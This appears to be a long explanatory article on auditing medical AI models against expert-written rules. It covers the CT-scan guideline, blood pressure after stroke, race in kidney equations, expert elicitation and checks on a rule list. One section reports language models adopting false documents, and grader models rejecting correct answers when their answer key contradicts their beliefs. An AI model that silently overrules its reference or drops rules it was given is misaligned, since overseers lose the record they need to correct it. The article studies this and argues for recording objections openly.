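Suppose a clinic uses a model that takes a patient's age, sex and symptoms and suggests investigations. One of the NICE recommendations that Gupta and colleagues translated is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over with weight loss and at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or new-onset diabetes.

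The agent starts by retrieving the passage. It should search for recommendations whose conditions fit the target's inputs, not just for passages on the same topic. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a matching step that hides each rule's recommended action, because a model that sees an attractive action tends to think the rule applies even when its condition does not hold. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy fell when the pool of candidate rules grew from 100 to 1,000. Even models given only the right rules answered correctly just 74% to 90% of the time, so the agent should do more than read the passage.

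It then drafts a relation. Let *w* be 1 if the patient has lost weight, and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>7</sub> be 1 for each of the other symptoms present:

if age ≥ 60, *w* = 1 and *s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>7</sub> ≥ 1, then *f*(*x*) includes an urgent CT scan.

The relation works in one direction only. This recommendation does not rule out a scan for a 59-year-old, so suggesting one is not a violation. The radiotherapy protocol, in contrast, covered every request, so its code could detect unnecessary escalations as well as missed ones. The draft also needs a rule for missing information. The solver that Gupta and colleagues used treats an unrecorded symptom as absent, whereas Kim and colleagues' code has a third value for "unknown". If the clinic's model accepts incomplete records, the agent should use the third value and refer those cases to a person.

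Next, a clinician reviews the draft. Gupta and colleagues showed their reviewers the original text, the code and a plain-language version of the code. The agent can add example patients for whom different readings of the passage give different results. Mazza and Levi generated such counterexamples automatically and improved accuracy on three of their four tasks, though a language model decided the correct answers, which the clinician would do here. Suppose the draft omits "urgent", and the agent presents a 66-year-old with weight loss and back pain for whom the target suggests a routine scan. This answer passes under the draft, but the clinician rejects it, which reveals the omission. The clinician also has to decide what "consider" requires of the model, for instance that the scan appear somewhere on its list.

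*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking railway signalling data that assigns a reviewer to everything a language model writes and sends rejected work back to be redone. Reviewing a long program takes more help, because the clinician may be unable to read it. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a formal specification, a checking program and a machine-checked proof that the two agree, so a person has to review only the specification. For a relation as short as this one, the proof would save little work.

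Before testing the real target, the agent should confirm that the program catches a known violation, for example by running it on a copy of the model that never suggests a scan. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar check for company policies. If its program misses an intended violation, a language model determines whether the error is in the logic or in the questions that extract the facts, and fixes it.

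The program can then test the relation exhaustively. The seven symptoms have 127 combinations with at least one present, so ages 60 to 100 and two sexes give 127 × 41 × 2 = 10,414 patients. If the target omits the scan only for people aged 60 to 64 whose sole other symptom is new-onset diabetes, the program will find all ten failures, and the agent can report them as one group with the guideline passage attached.

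The agent can use its own medical knowledge to propose further relations. For instance, it may propose that the target should also react to weight loss and jaundice in a 55-year-old. It can test this immediately, but should list the result as a question until it finds a supporting passage and a clinician approves the new relation.

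## What happens to an audit when the expert knowledge is wrong?

A clinician can approve a relation that later turns out to be false, or a list of plausible inputs that leaves out some real patients. Some of these errors cause false alarms. Others cause the audit to miss real faults, and its report can then look just like a report on a sound model.

### Errors in the range of inputs

Setting a minimum age of 60 for stroke patients would make *P* much too narrow, because the audit would ignore nearly one patient in six. Leonardi-Bee, Bath and colleagues (2002), in *Blood Pressure and Clinical Outcomes in the International Stroke Trial*, analysed 17,398 patients from the trial behind Liu and Yang's models, and 15.9% of them were under 60.

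A search procedure can impose a similar limit without anyone listing it as an assumption. The script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison considered only subgroups containing 2% to 50% of patients. This limit excluded none of the planted subgroups in their study, which contained 6% to 13% of patients. But only 1.4% of the patients that Leonardi-Bee and colleagues analysed were unconscious, so the script would probably have skipped a flaw confined to them.

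A *P* that is too wide can cause misses as well as false alarms, because the agent wastes queries on patients who cannot exist. Suppose a fault affects one possible patient in 200, and the agent tests 1,000 random profiles. If all the profiles are possible, the agent has a 99% chance of hitting the fault at least once (1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>). If only a tenth are possible, the chance falls to 39% (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>).

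### Errors in the relations

If a relation in *R* is false, a correct model violates it, so every run produces a false alarm. If someone then changes the model to satisfy the relation, the audit has caused a fault.

If the expert knowledge omits a relation, nobody tests for the corresponding fault, and any program that checks the agent's reports has the same gap. Liu and Yang's auditor made 43 claims that an effect ran the wrong way for factors outside their list of ten. Their program could not check any of these claims because it had no established direction to compare them with.

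The worst case is a false relation that matches a mistake in the target, because the auditor then accepts the mistake as correct. This is more likely than it may seem, since the expert, the auditor and the target's builders may all have learned from the same literature. Published expert judgements can also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues found that one published label for an attention head held in only 42% of the texts they checked.

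### Why false alarms are easier to find than misses

A program can rerun the inputs in a reported finding and remove reports that misdescribe the target, but it will confirm every false alarm that comes from a false relation. Someone who knows the subject has to catch those by checking whether the patient could exist and whether the relation holds for that patient.

When an audit misses a fault, its report contains nothing about that fault to check. If the report does not mention the minimum age of 60, it will read the same whether the target handles a 35-year-old well or badly. A hospital can estimate how many reports are right by checking a sample, but this will not show how many faults the audit missed.

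Planting flaws can show how many an audit misses, but only where someone thinks to plant them. If the expert who set the minimum age also chooses the flaws, they will probably all affect patients over 60, and the audit could find every one without revealing that it overlooks younger patients.

### How many of the reports would be right?

Even a small share of false relations can produce most of an audit's reports. Suppose the target truly violates 2.5% of the relations on a list, and the agent catches 96% of these violations, the rate at which Liu and Yang's auditor found planted flaws. Suppose 5% of the relations are wrong and always trigger a report on a correct model. Out of 1,000 relations, the target violates 25, and the agent reports 24 of them. Of the other 975, about 49 are wrong and produce false alarms. The agent therefore makes 73 reports, and about a third of them are right.

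In general, if *v* is the share of relations truly violated, *s* the share of violations caught and *w* the share of relations that are wrong,

share of reports that are right = *vs* / (*vs* + *w*(1 − *v*)),

which here is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.04875), or 33%. The table varies *v* and *w* and keeps *s* at 96%.

| Relations that are wrong | 0.5% truly violated | 2.5% truly violated | 10% truly violated |
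|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 71% | 91% |
| 5% | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 52% |

Even a search that caught every violation would raise the share only from 33% to 34%, whereas halving the number of wrong relations would raise it to about 50%. The table also shows that the same list of relations becomes less useful as targets improve, because true violations become rarer while the false alarms continue.

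These percentages are invented, and a real list could be worse. In the oil-cooler study by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 25.9% of the tests raised false alarms. If *w* were that high and *v* were 2.5%, about 9% of reports would be right. But a wrong relation may not trigger a report every time. If the wrong 5% triggered one only half the time, about half of the reports would be right. One false relation can also cause many false alarms across different models, and correcting it removes them all.

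The formula leaves out faults that no listed test could reveal. Suppose one true relation in five is missing from *R*, and one fault in ten affects only patients outside *P*. If these gaps are independent, the audit catches 69% of the faults (0.96 × 0.8 × 0.9), although the agent still catches 96% of the violations it tests for.

### Blood pressure after a stroke

Leonardi-Bee and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between blood pressure soon after a stroke and the risk of early death. The odds of death within 14 days were lowest at a systolic pressure of around 150 mmHg. They rose by 17.9% for every 10 mmHg below that and by 3.8% for every 10 mmHg above it, or by 15.5% and 4.8% after adjustment for age, consciousness and other factors. The paper describes the danger of low pressure as a new finding, so a careful expert could have written the rule "higher blood pressure, higher risk"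 before 2002. The rule would have been a natural one to write, because high pressure makes a first stroke more likely and most earlier studies had linked high pressure soon after a stroke with a poor outcome.

An auditor that changes only blood pressure should use the adjusted figures. A 15.5% rise in the odds adds log(1.155), or 0.144, to the log-odds. For a model that has learned the U-shape correctly,

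*f*(patient at 150 mmHg) − *f*(same patient at 120 mmHg) = −3 × 0.144 = −0.43.

The rule requires this difference to be zero or more, so the agent would report a violation even though the model is correct. Rerunning the test would only confirm the violation.

The rule would approve a model in which the log-odds of death rise in a straight line by 0.047 per 10 mmHg, even though this matches the trial only above 150 mmHg. For a patient whose risk of death would be 5% at 150 mmHg, the U-shape gives a risk of 8.6% at 110 mmHg, but the straight line gives 4.2%. The model would therefore underestimate the risk of a patient in danger by about half.

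The rule does suit a model that predicts recurrence, because in the same patients the rate of another ischaemic stroke within 14 days rose by 4.2% for every 10 mmHg increase. For death or dependency at six months, the U-shaped curve was much shallower, and the rise above 150 mmHg could have been due to chance. An expert who writes "risk" without naming the outcome therefore leaves the rule open to misuse, even if they had a true version in mind.

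### Race in kidney-function equations

Doctors assess kidneys by their filtration rate, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine in the blood. For years, the standard American equations included the patient's race. The *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* gives the size of the adjustment for Black patients, which raised the estimate by 21.2% in one equation and 15.9% in its successor. An auditor working from the guideline in 2020 could have required

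*f*(Black patient) = 1.159 × *f*(same patient recorded as not Black).

A model that ignored race would have failed this test for every patient. The adjustment also affected diagnoses, because it turned an estimate of 55 into 64, and an estimate below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared several equations with directly measured filtration rates in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error of three equations that use creatinine alone.

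| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Accuracy alone does not explain why the old rule fell out of use, since the difference in error between the two groups was smaller with race in the equation (3.2) than without it (7.6). Inker and colleagues give other reasons for dropping race, including that it is a social rather than a biological category and that its use may contribute to racism in medicine. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a US task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the new equation immediately. The European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the old equation, but without separate values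 for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*.

An auditor might replace the old relation with its opposite, that race must not change the estimate. Both race-free equations in the table satisfy this by design, including the one that puts Black patients 7.1 too low. Deleting the race term after a failed audit would therefore let a model pass the next one with a larger error than before. So the auditor needs two relations, one for the policy on race and one for how close the estimates are to measured values in each group. A model can meet the first and still improve on the second, as when adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gave race-free equations that were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

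### What does an agent do with a false document?

An agent may follow a false rule even when it would have answered correctly without it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six language models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and sports records, giving them a document that contained the answer, often altered. When their own answers were right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

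The models adopted subtle errors more often than blatant ones. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but kept 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The models also followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers, or when the prompt told them to use their judgement. Showing GPT-4o four more documents made it adopt the error less often, but also made it use correct documents slightly less.

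Newer models are not generally less likely to accept false statements. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before factual questions, many of them about who made a film or book. The table shows how often two of the models gave the false answer.

| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The false sentence comes with the question | 98.4% | 99.1% |
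| The model has already given its own answer | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| The prompt warns of errors and tells the model to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway. But in a version that quoted the model's own answer back to it, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude for 93.2%. Having already answered in an earlier turn helped most with well-known facts, where both models followed the false sentence about 71% of the time. Telling the models to use their own knowledge made the largest difference, although DeepSeek V3 still followed the false sentence 71% of the time.

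Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge may work less well when a document is convincing. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 this instruction and showed it a passage. It chose the answer matching its own belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages came from existing collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. A well-written guideline with an old cut-off is probably closer to these passages than to a bare sentence about a film director.

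The model's own knowledge may also be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the consensus had changed, and all eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge. Giving an agent the current guideline should correct this, but the agent may incorporate only part of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the updated text for revised recommendations. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even for the strongest model, the gap between these two rates was 20.1 percentage points. Two clinicians examined 300 answers, selected to include many difficult cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

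Documents may also be least persuasive about the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted the models' resistance better than how well known it was. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse, but with mostly stable facts.

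### Wrong hints

A mistaken belief can also reach the agent as a hint, for example if a hospital says it suspects a particular input. Programmers often include their theory of the cause when they report a bug, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that a plausible but wrong theory frequently misleads coding agents.

An agent can also fixate on a wrong idea that no expert gave it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose cloud-computing failures, counts a model as anchoring when it settles on a cause after considering fewer than two reasonable alternatives. In the paper's example, the model immediately attributes the failure to high memory usage and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts.

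Early information can keep influencing agents after better evidence arrives. In the simulated medical cases of *Ask WhAI* (2025), notes that entered a patient's record early strongly affected the agents' later reasoning, even when new evidence contradicted the notes. Hiding those notes reduced the effect. The agents changed their views most reliably when a moderator or a prompt pointed out the contradiction.

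*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the order of documents affects the final answer more when agents search for and open the documents themselves than when they receive all the evidence at the start. An auditor that looks up guidelines as it works may therefore be easier to mislead than it appears in tests that put everything in the prompt.

Sometimes the agent learns the true rule but does not discard the false one. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to work out which keys matched which boxes after receiving a misleading rule. Its final program matched them by number if the key had a number, and by colour if it did not. It completed the task even though one of these two rules was the misleading one. An auditor could similarly keep a false relation and apply it to patients the correct one does not cover. Running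 the audit again without the expert's hint would help show which findings depend on it.

### Should the agent be free to overrule its instructions?

If the agent knows that blood pressure has a U-shaped link to outcome, it seems perverse to make it flag a correct model as faulty. Wu and colleagues tested a simple way to let a language model overrule a document. A program kept the language model's own answer if it was relatively more confident in that answer than in the one it gave with the document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of all answers in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

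The method reduced errors overall partly because the document was wrong in about half of the disagreements. When the document was right, GPT-4o's rate of wrongly keeping its own answer rose from about 4% to 17%. When the document was wrong, the rate of wrongly following it fell from 61% to 21%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the method helps only if documents are wrong in more than about a quarter of disagreements.

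Models can also overrule a reference when their only job is to apply it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark answers against an answer key, then replaced the correct answers in the key with wrong ones. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new key. The problem disappeared when the new key agreed with the model's belief. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on every set of questions, so newer models may be much better at applying a reference that contradicts their beliefs.

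In an audit, the most valuable expert knowledge is often what the agent would not have guessed. In the pneumonia case, a doctor choosing patients for home treatment needs the rule that asthma must not lower the predicted risk, but the hospital records and published death rates for some other diseases suggest that it should. An agent free to overrule the doctor could cite real evidence for dropping the one rule that exposes the danger of sending asthma patients home.

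Suppose the agent drops 60% of the wrong relations and 5% of the correct ones. In the earlier calculation, this raises the share of reports that are right from 33% to 54%, but lowers the share of violations caught from 96% to 91%. About three in five of the dropped relations are correct, because correct relations are so much more common.

The agent can avoid these losses by running every test as written and recording any objection next to the result. For blood pressure, it would report the drop in risk between 120 and 150 mmHg and note that the same drop appears in the trial data. A stroke physician could then dismiss the finding and correct the rule. If the agent dropped the rule without a note, the physician would not know that it had made a decision.

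## How can expert knowledge be collected and checked before it is used?

A stroke physician will readily say that atrial fibrillation worsens a patient's outlook. Before an auditing agent can test a model against that statement, someone has to find out how much it worsens the outlook, for which patients, and how sure the physician is, and should also check the answers.

### Asking experts for ranges

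Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for turning an expert's beliefs about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. Health economists use it to estimate quantities that trials don't measure, such as how long patients survive after a trial ends.

Few physicians think in log-odds, so the interviewer should ask about numbers of patients. Suppose that 20 in 100 patients of a certain kind die within six months without atrial fibrillation. The interviewer asks how many would die if all 100 had it. The physician gives 21 as the lowest believable number, 33 as the highest, and then 26 as a middle value. On the log-odds scale, these answers mean that atrial fibrillation adds between 0.06 and 0.68, with a middle value of 0.34. A model that adds 1.5 would pass a test that checks only the direction of the effect, but 1.5 is so far outside the physician's range that the agent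 should ask about it.

The order of the questions matters because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five protocols, and in all of them the expert gives the limits first. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers four techniques for getting the rest of the distribution. In one, bisection, the expert names a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way. In another, trial roulette, the expert spreads chips over a row of bins, so a bin with 3 of 20 chips gets a probability of 15%.

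The Sheffield method, SHELF, combines several experts' answers through discussion. Each expert first answers a facilitator's questions separately. The group then meets, and the facilitator explores why the answers differ. If the experts still disagree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe their views. Soares and colleagues warn that the push for consensus can make the final range too narrow.

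Roger Cooke's classical method keeps the experts' answers separate and scores each expert on seed questions, whose answers the organisers can check. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts are otherwise hard to validate, because people consult them when other data do not exist. One study of future antibiotic resistance used ten seed questions about resistance rates in earlier years. For a stroke audit, a seed question could be what share of patients in a large trial were under 60.

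For each question, the expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These values mark off four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p*<sub>i</sub> are these expected shares and *s*<sub>i</sub> the actual ones, the mismatch is

*D* = *s*<sub>1</sub> log(*s*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *s*<sub>4</sub> log(*s*<sub>4</sub>/*p*<sub>4</sub>),

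where an empty interval adds 0. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With *N* seed questions, the usual approximation compares 2*ND* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration score |
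|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges contained only four of the ten true answers, when they should have contained about nine. A second score, information, rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane) describes how the two scores combine into a weight for each expert. If the weight is the product of the two scores and B's information score is twice A's, B still gets less than 1% of the total weight.

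Good seed questions can be hard to find, and the scoring can favour an expert who is well informed but biased. Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for choosing one protocol over another. For an audit, keeping the experts' answers separate is probably better, at least at first, because disagreement shows which relations are too uncertain to treat as hard rules.

Seed questions can also test an expert's confidence in yes-or-no relations. If a physician is 95% sure of each of 20 relations that the organisers can check, about one should turn out false. If five do, the physician is almost certainly overconfident, and perhaps a quarter of the similar relations on the list are wrong.

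### Letting an expert steer the tests

Experts may not think of everything they know in an interview, and some of it comes out only when they see a concrete case. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) applies this idea in a tool called AdaTest. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment model should not rate "I am a racial minority" as negative. GPT-3 then writes a batch of similar tests, and a program runs them on the target model and lists the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests, which go into GPT-3's prompt for the next round.

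The user mainly judges what the target should do. In one round, GPT-3 proposed that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user had to recognise that this was wrong.

Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with the older method CheckList. In a second experiment, more relevant to domain knowledge, Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, to find acceptable political statements that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged. Other people confirmed these tests about twice as often when the writers expressed their own side's views as when they role-played the other side. This suggests that a data scientist or an agent may be a poor substitute for a physician.

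Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) also tried to pass on experts' strategies in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They watched six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms audit a sentiment model, and turned what they saw into five prompt templates. Users can use one template to request tests that fit a pattern, such as "The employee gives their best effort but" followed by a mild fault. The new tool, AdaTest++, also let users answer "Not sure" instead of "Pass" or "Fail".

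Six practitioners then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each and found about 0.83 failures a minute, most of them in tests that the language model had written. Earlier users of AdaTest had found 0.6 to 2 a minute, and the new study had no control group, so we can't tell from it whether the templates helped. The six practitioners created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped, so an audit that relies on one expert could miss much of what a second would think of. The "Not sure" answers revealed questions that the task definition left open, such as whether "She is an illegal immigrant" is a negative sentence.

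Some later tools use a language model to judge validity. *AdaT²* (2026), which tests conversational agents, compares its model's labels with a human expert's on 60 tests for an airline agent. Labels from two models of other families, given the same prompt, matched the expert's less often than those of *AdaT²*'s model.

### Two proposals for involving experts

Barez's research agenda of January 2026 proposes a system that would let experts question the target in their own terms. Nobody has yet built or tested the whole system. A second model would read the target's internal activations, and an agent would translate that model's findings for the expert. The agent would first link a component to a general concept, such as the size of a number. It would then link that concept to a term from the expert's field, such as the patient's age, using an ontology (a structured vocabulary of the field)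 or the expert's feedback. The explanation would list the factors in order of influence.

Barez would judge these explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. The main measure is the share of known errors that experts find with the explanation, compared with the share they find with no explanation or with the target's own account of its reasoning. Barez would also measure how quickly experts find the errors and how often they flag correct predictions as errors. These measures are better than expert satisfaction, since explanations have made fraud reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

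The system would also change the target permanently when an expert corrects it, which is risky if the expert is wrong. In one of Barez's examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the target suggests a lung infection. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable explanation and describes steering the target toward it. But jet lag does not cause shortness of breath, and a physician would worry about a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely. The checks Barez plans after each edit mainly test whether the edit worked and what else it changed, so they might not catch a mistaken correction like this.

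*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, published in November 2026, pays more attention to the quality of expert knowledge. It proposes TRUST, five tiers for grading methods that explain models. The second tier requires an independent, established and trusted source of domain knowledge. The paper also recommends that experts review results blind, with negative controls mixed in. In a study of an inherited heart disease, for instance, biologists reviewed a mix of gene interactions that a method had ranked highly, mid-ranked ones and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five findings the method had suggested. However, developing this method inspired the TRUST tiers, so its success is not an independent test of them.

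An auditor could estimate how many errors an expert's review misses by adding negative controls, which are relations known to be false, to the list being reviewed. Suppose an agent drafts 100 relations and the auditor adds ten false ones, such as established effects with the direction reversed. If a clinician approves three of the ten, the review lets through roughly 30% of false relations. If 10% of the agent's drafts are wrong and the clinician also rejects 5% of the correct ones, about 3.4% of the approved drafts are still wrong.

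The TRUST proposal suggests saving experts' time by choosing cases near the target's decision boundary or in high-risk groups, and by clustering similar cases so that the expert judges each pattern only once. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning each expert session into several test cases and reference answers for later audits.

### Testing the list before the audit

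The most direct check is to test each relation on real records that were not used to write the list or train the target. "Risk rises with blood pressure" would have failed this check on the stroke trial's data. A relation that fails should go back to the expert instead of being discarded immediately. For example, the rule that asthma must not lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk also fails on hospital records, but it is right for decisions about home treatment.

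The records should also come from the setting where people will use the target. In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) had language models study the cases that a simple model predicted worst and write formulas for what it had missed. In one task, predicting how much protein a test-tube mixture would produce, they applied formulas from one experimental batch unchanged to others. The formulas improved predictions in 95.3% of comparisons when the new batch followed the same reagent protocol, but in only 2.7% when it followed a different one. The gap was smaller but still large when each formula had to predict the yield on its own (51.7% against 8.8%).

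Disagreement between experts is another warning sign. At least two experts should judge each relation separately before they discuss it. If one accepts that risk rises with blood pressure and the other rejects it, the first may mean the risk of another stroke and the second the risk of early death. Naming the outcome would resolve that disagreement. If they still disagree, the relation should be a soft rule at most. Agreement is weaker evidence that a relation is right than disagreement is that something is wrong, since both experts may have learned from the same textbooks.

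The auditor can estimate the false alarm rate by running the whole audit on clean models. These models should be trained on good data and approved by a specialist. They should not be built to satisfy the list of relations, because a model that obeys every relation by design cannot expose a false one. The auditor needs dozens of clean models to measure a low false alarm rate.

The agent should be allowed to report nothing. Rezaei and Krishnan scrambled the outcomes in the protein data, which left no real pattern to find. A language model explicitly allowed to report nothing did so in four out of five runs on the scrambled data and in none of the runs on the real data.

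The list should also be tested on models with planted flaws, to see whether it catches them. As with the CT scan rule, someone can run each test on a copy of a model altered to violate the relation being tested. This catches coding mistakes and tolerances that are too loose. The stroke study reversed only eight effects, which would be too few for a long list. A second person who has not seen the list should plant more flaws to find out what it misses.

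Another check is to corrupt a few entries on purpose and rerun the audit. If the agent still reports that the effect of atrial fibrillation is reversed after someone has reversed that entry, it is probably relying on its own prior knowledge rather than the list. If changing one entry alters many findings, that entry should be checked most carefully.

Rezaei and Krishnan did something similar when they shuffled the names of the reagents but left the numbers unchanged. The corrected model explained 65% of the variation in protein yield with the true names, 57% with neutral names and 49% with shuffled ones, so wrong names hurt performance more than uninformative ones. In three of the five runs with shuffled names, the explanations contradicted the true identities of the reagents. One described a plausible interaction between NAD and spermidine, although the two columns actually held folinic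 acid and HEPES.

### What should each entry record?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to trace every claim about a model's internals to the assumptions and evidence behind it, and that guidelines should stay open to revision. A list of medical relations also needs to be traceable and open to revision. Health agencies' experience shows that records of where expert knowledge came from can easily go missing. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, 23 of which were informed by expert opinion. Only four appraisals gave specific details of how the companies had collected that opinion.

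An entry for blood pressure after a stroke might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Relation | Risk is lowest near a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg and rises on both sides |
| Outcome | Death within 14 days |
| Scope | Patients who entered the trial within 48 hours of a stroke |
| Do not use for | Risk of another stroke |
| Strength | True on average, with possible exceptions |
| Source and date | Leonardi-Bee and colleagues, 2002 |
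| Checks | Who approved it, which records they tested it on, and when |

The date and source recorded for each entry let an auditor withdraw it later without missing anything that relied on it. When the standard equations for estimating kidney function dropped their adjustment for race in 2021, an auditor with these records could have found every relation that used the old adjustment and every past finding that depended on those relations.

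### Why not ask other language models to check the list?

Language models can review a long list in minutes, and several models could vote on each entry. But they learned from much of the same public text, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly approves a certain kind of false relation 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve such a relation less than 1% of the time. If they had all learned the same mistake, all three could approve it nearly 20% of the time, and the auditing agent would probably have learned that mistake too.

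Rezaei and Krishnan had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the formulas and explanations without telling them which method had produced each one. The three models largely agreed, and gave the explanations an average of 3.9 out of 5 for plausibility. Rezaei and Krishnan treat this agreement as evidence of consistency, not validity, because the models' training text overlaps.

The judges could detect some errors, as their average plausibility score fell to 2.4 on ten explanations written with shuffled reagent names. Readability hardly changed, at 4.2 compared with 4.3, so an explanation can read well and still be wrong. In a larger set of 100, individual judges flagged between 55 and 69 as inconsistent with the true names, while two human raters without specialist training flagged 80. The raters were not necessarily more accurate, since some explanations may have been consistent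 by chance, and Rezaei and Krishnan suspect that the raters flagged too many.

A model judge is therefore most likely to help with entries that contradict common knowledge, and least likely to help where common knowledge is wrong or out of date. It can also point out vague wording, missing outcomes and conflicting entries, which helps an expert decide what to read first. Even for this, the auditor should first compare the judge's verdicts with an expert's on a sample of entries, as *AdaT²* does. The sample should include some deliberately false entries. If the judge approves many of them, the auditor should not use it to screen the rest.
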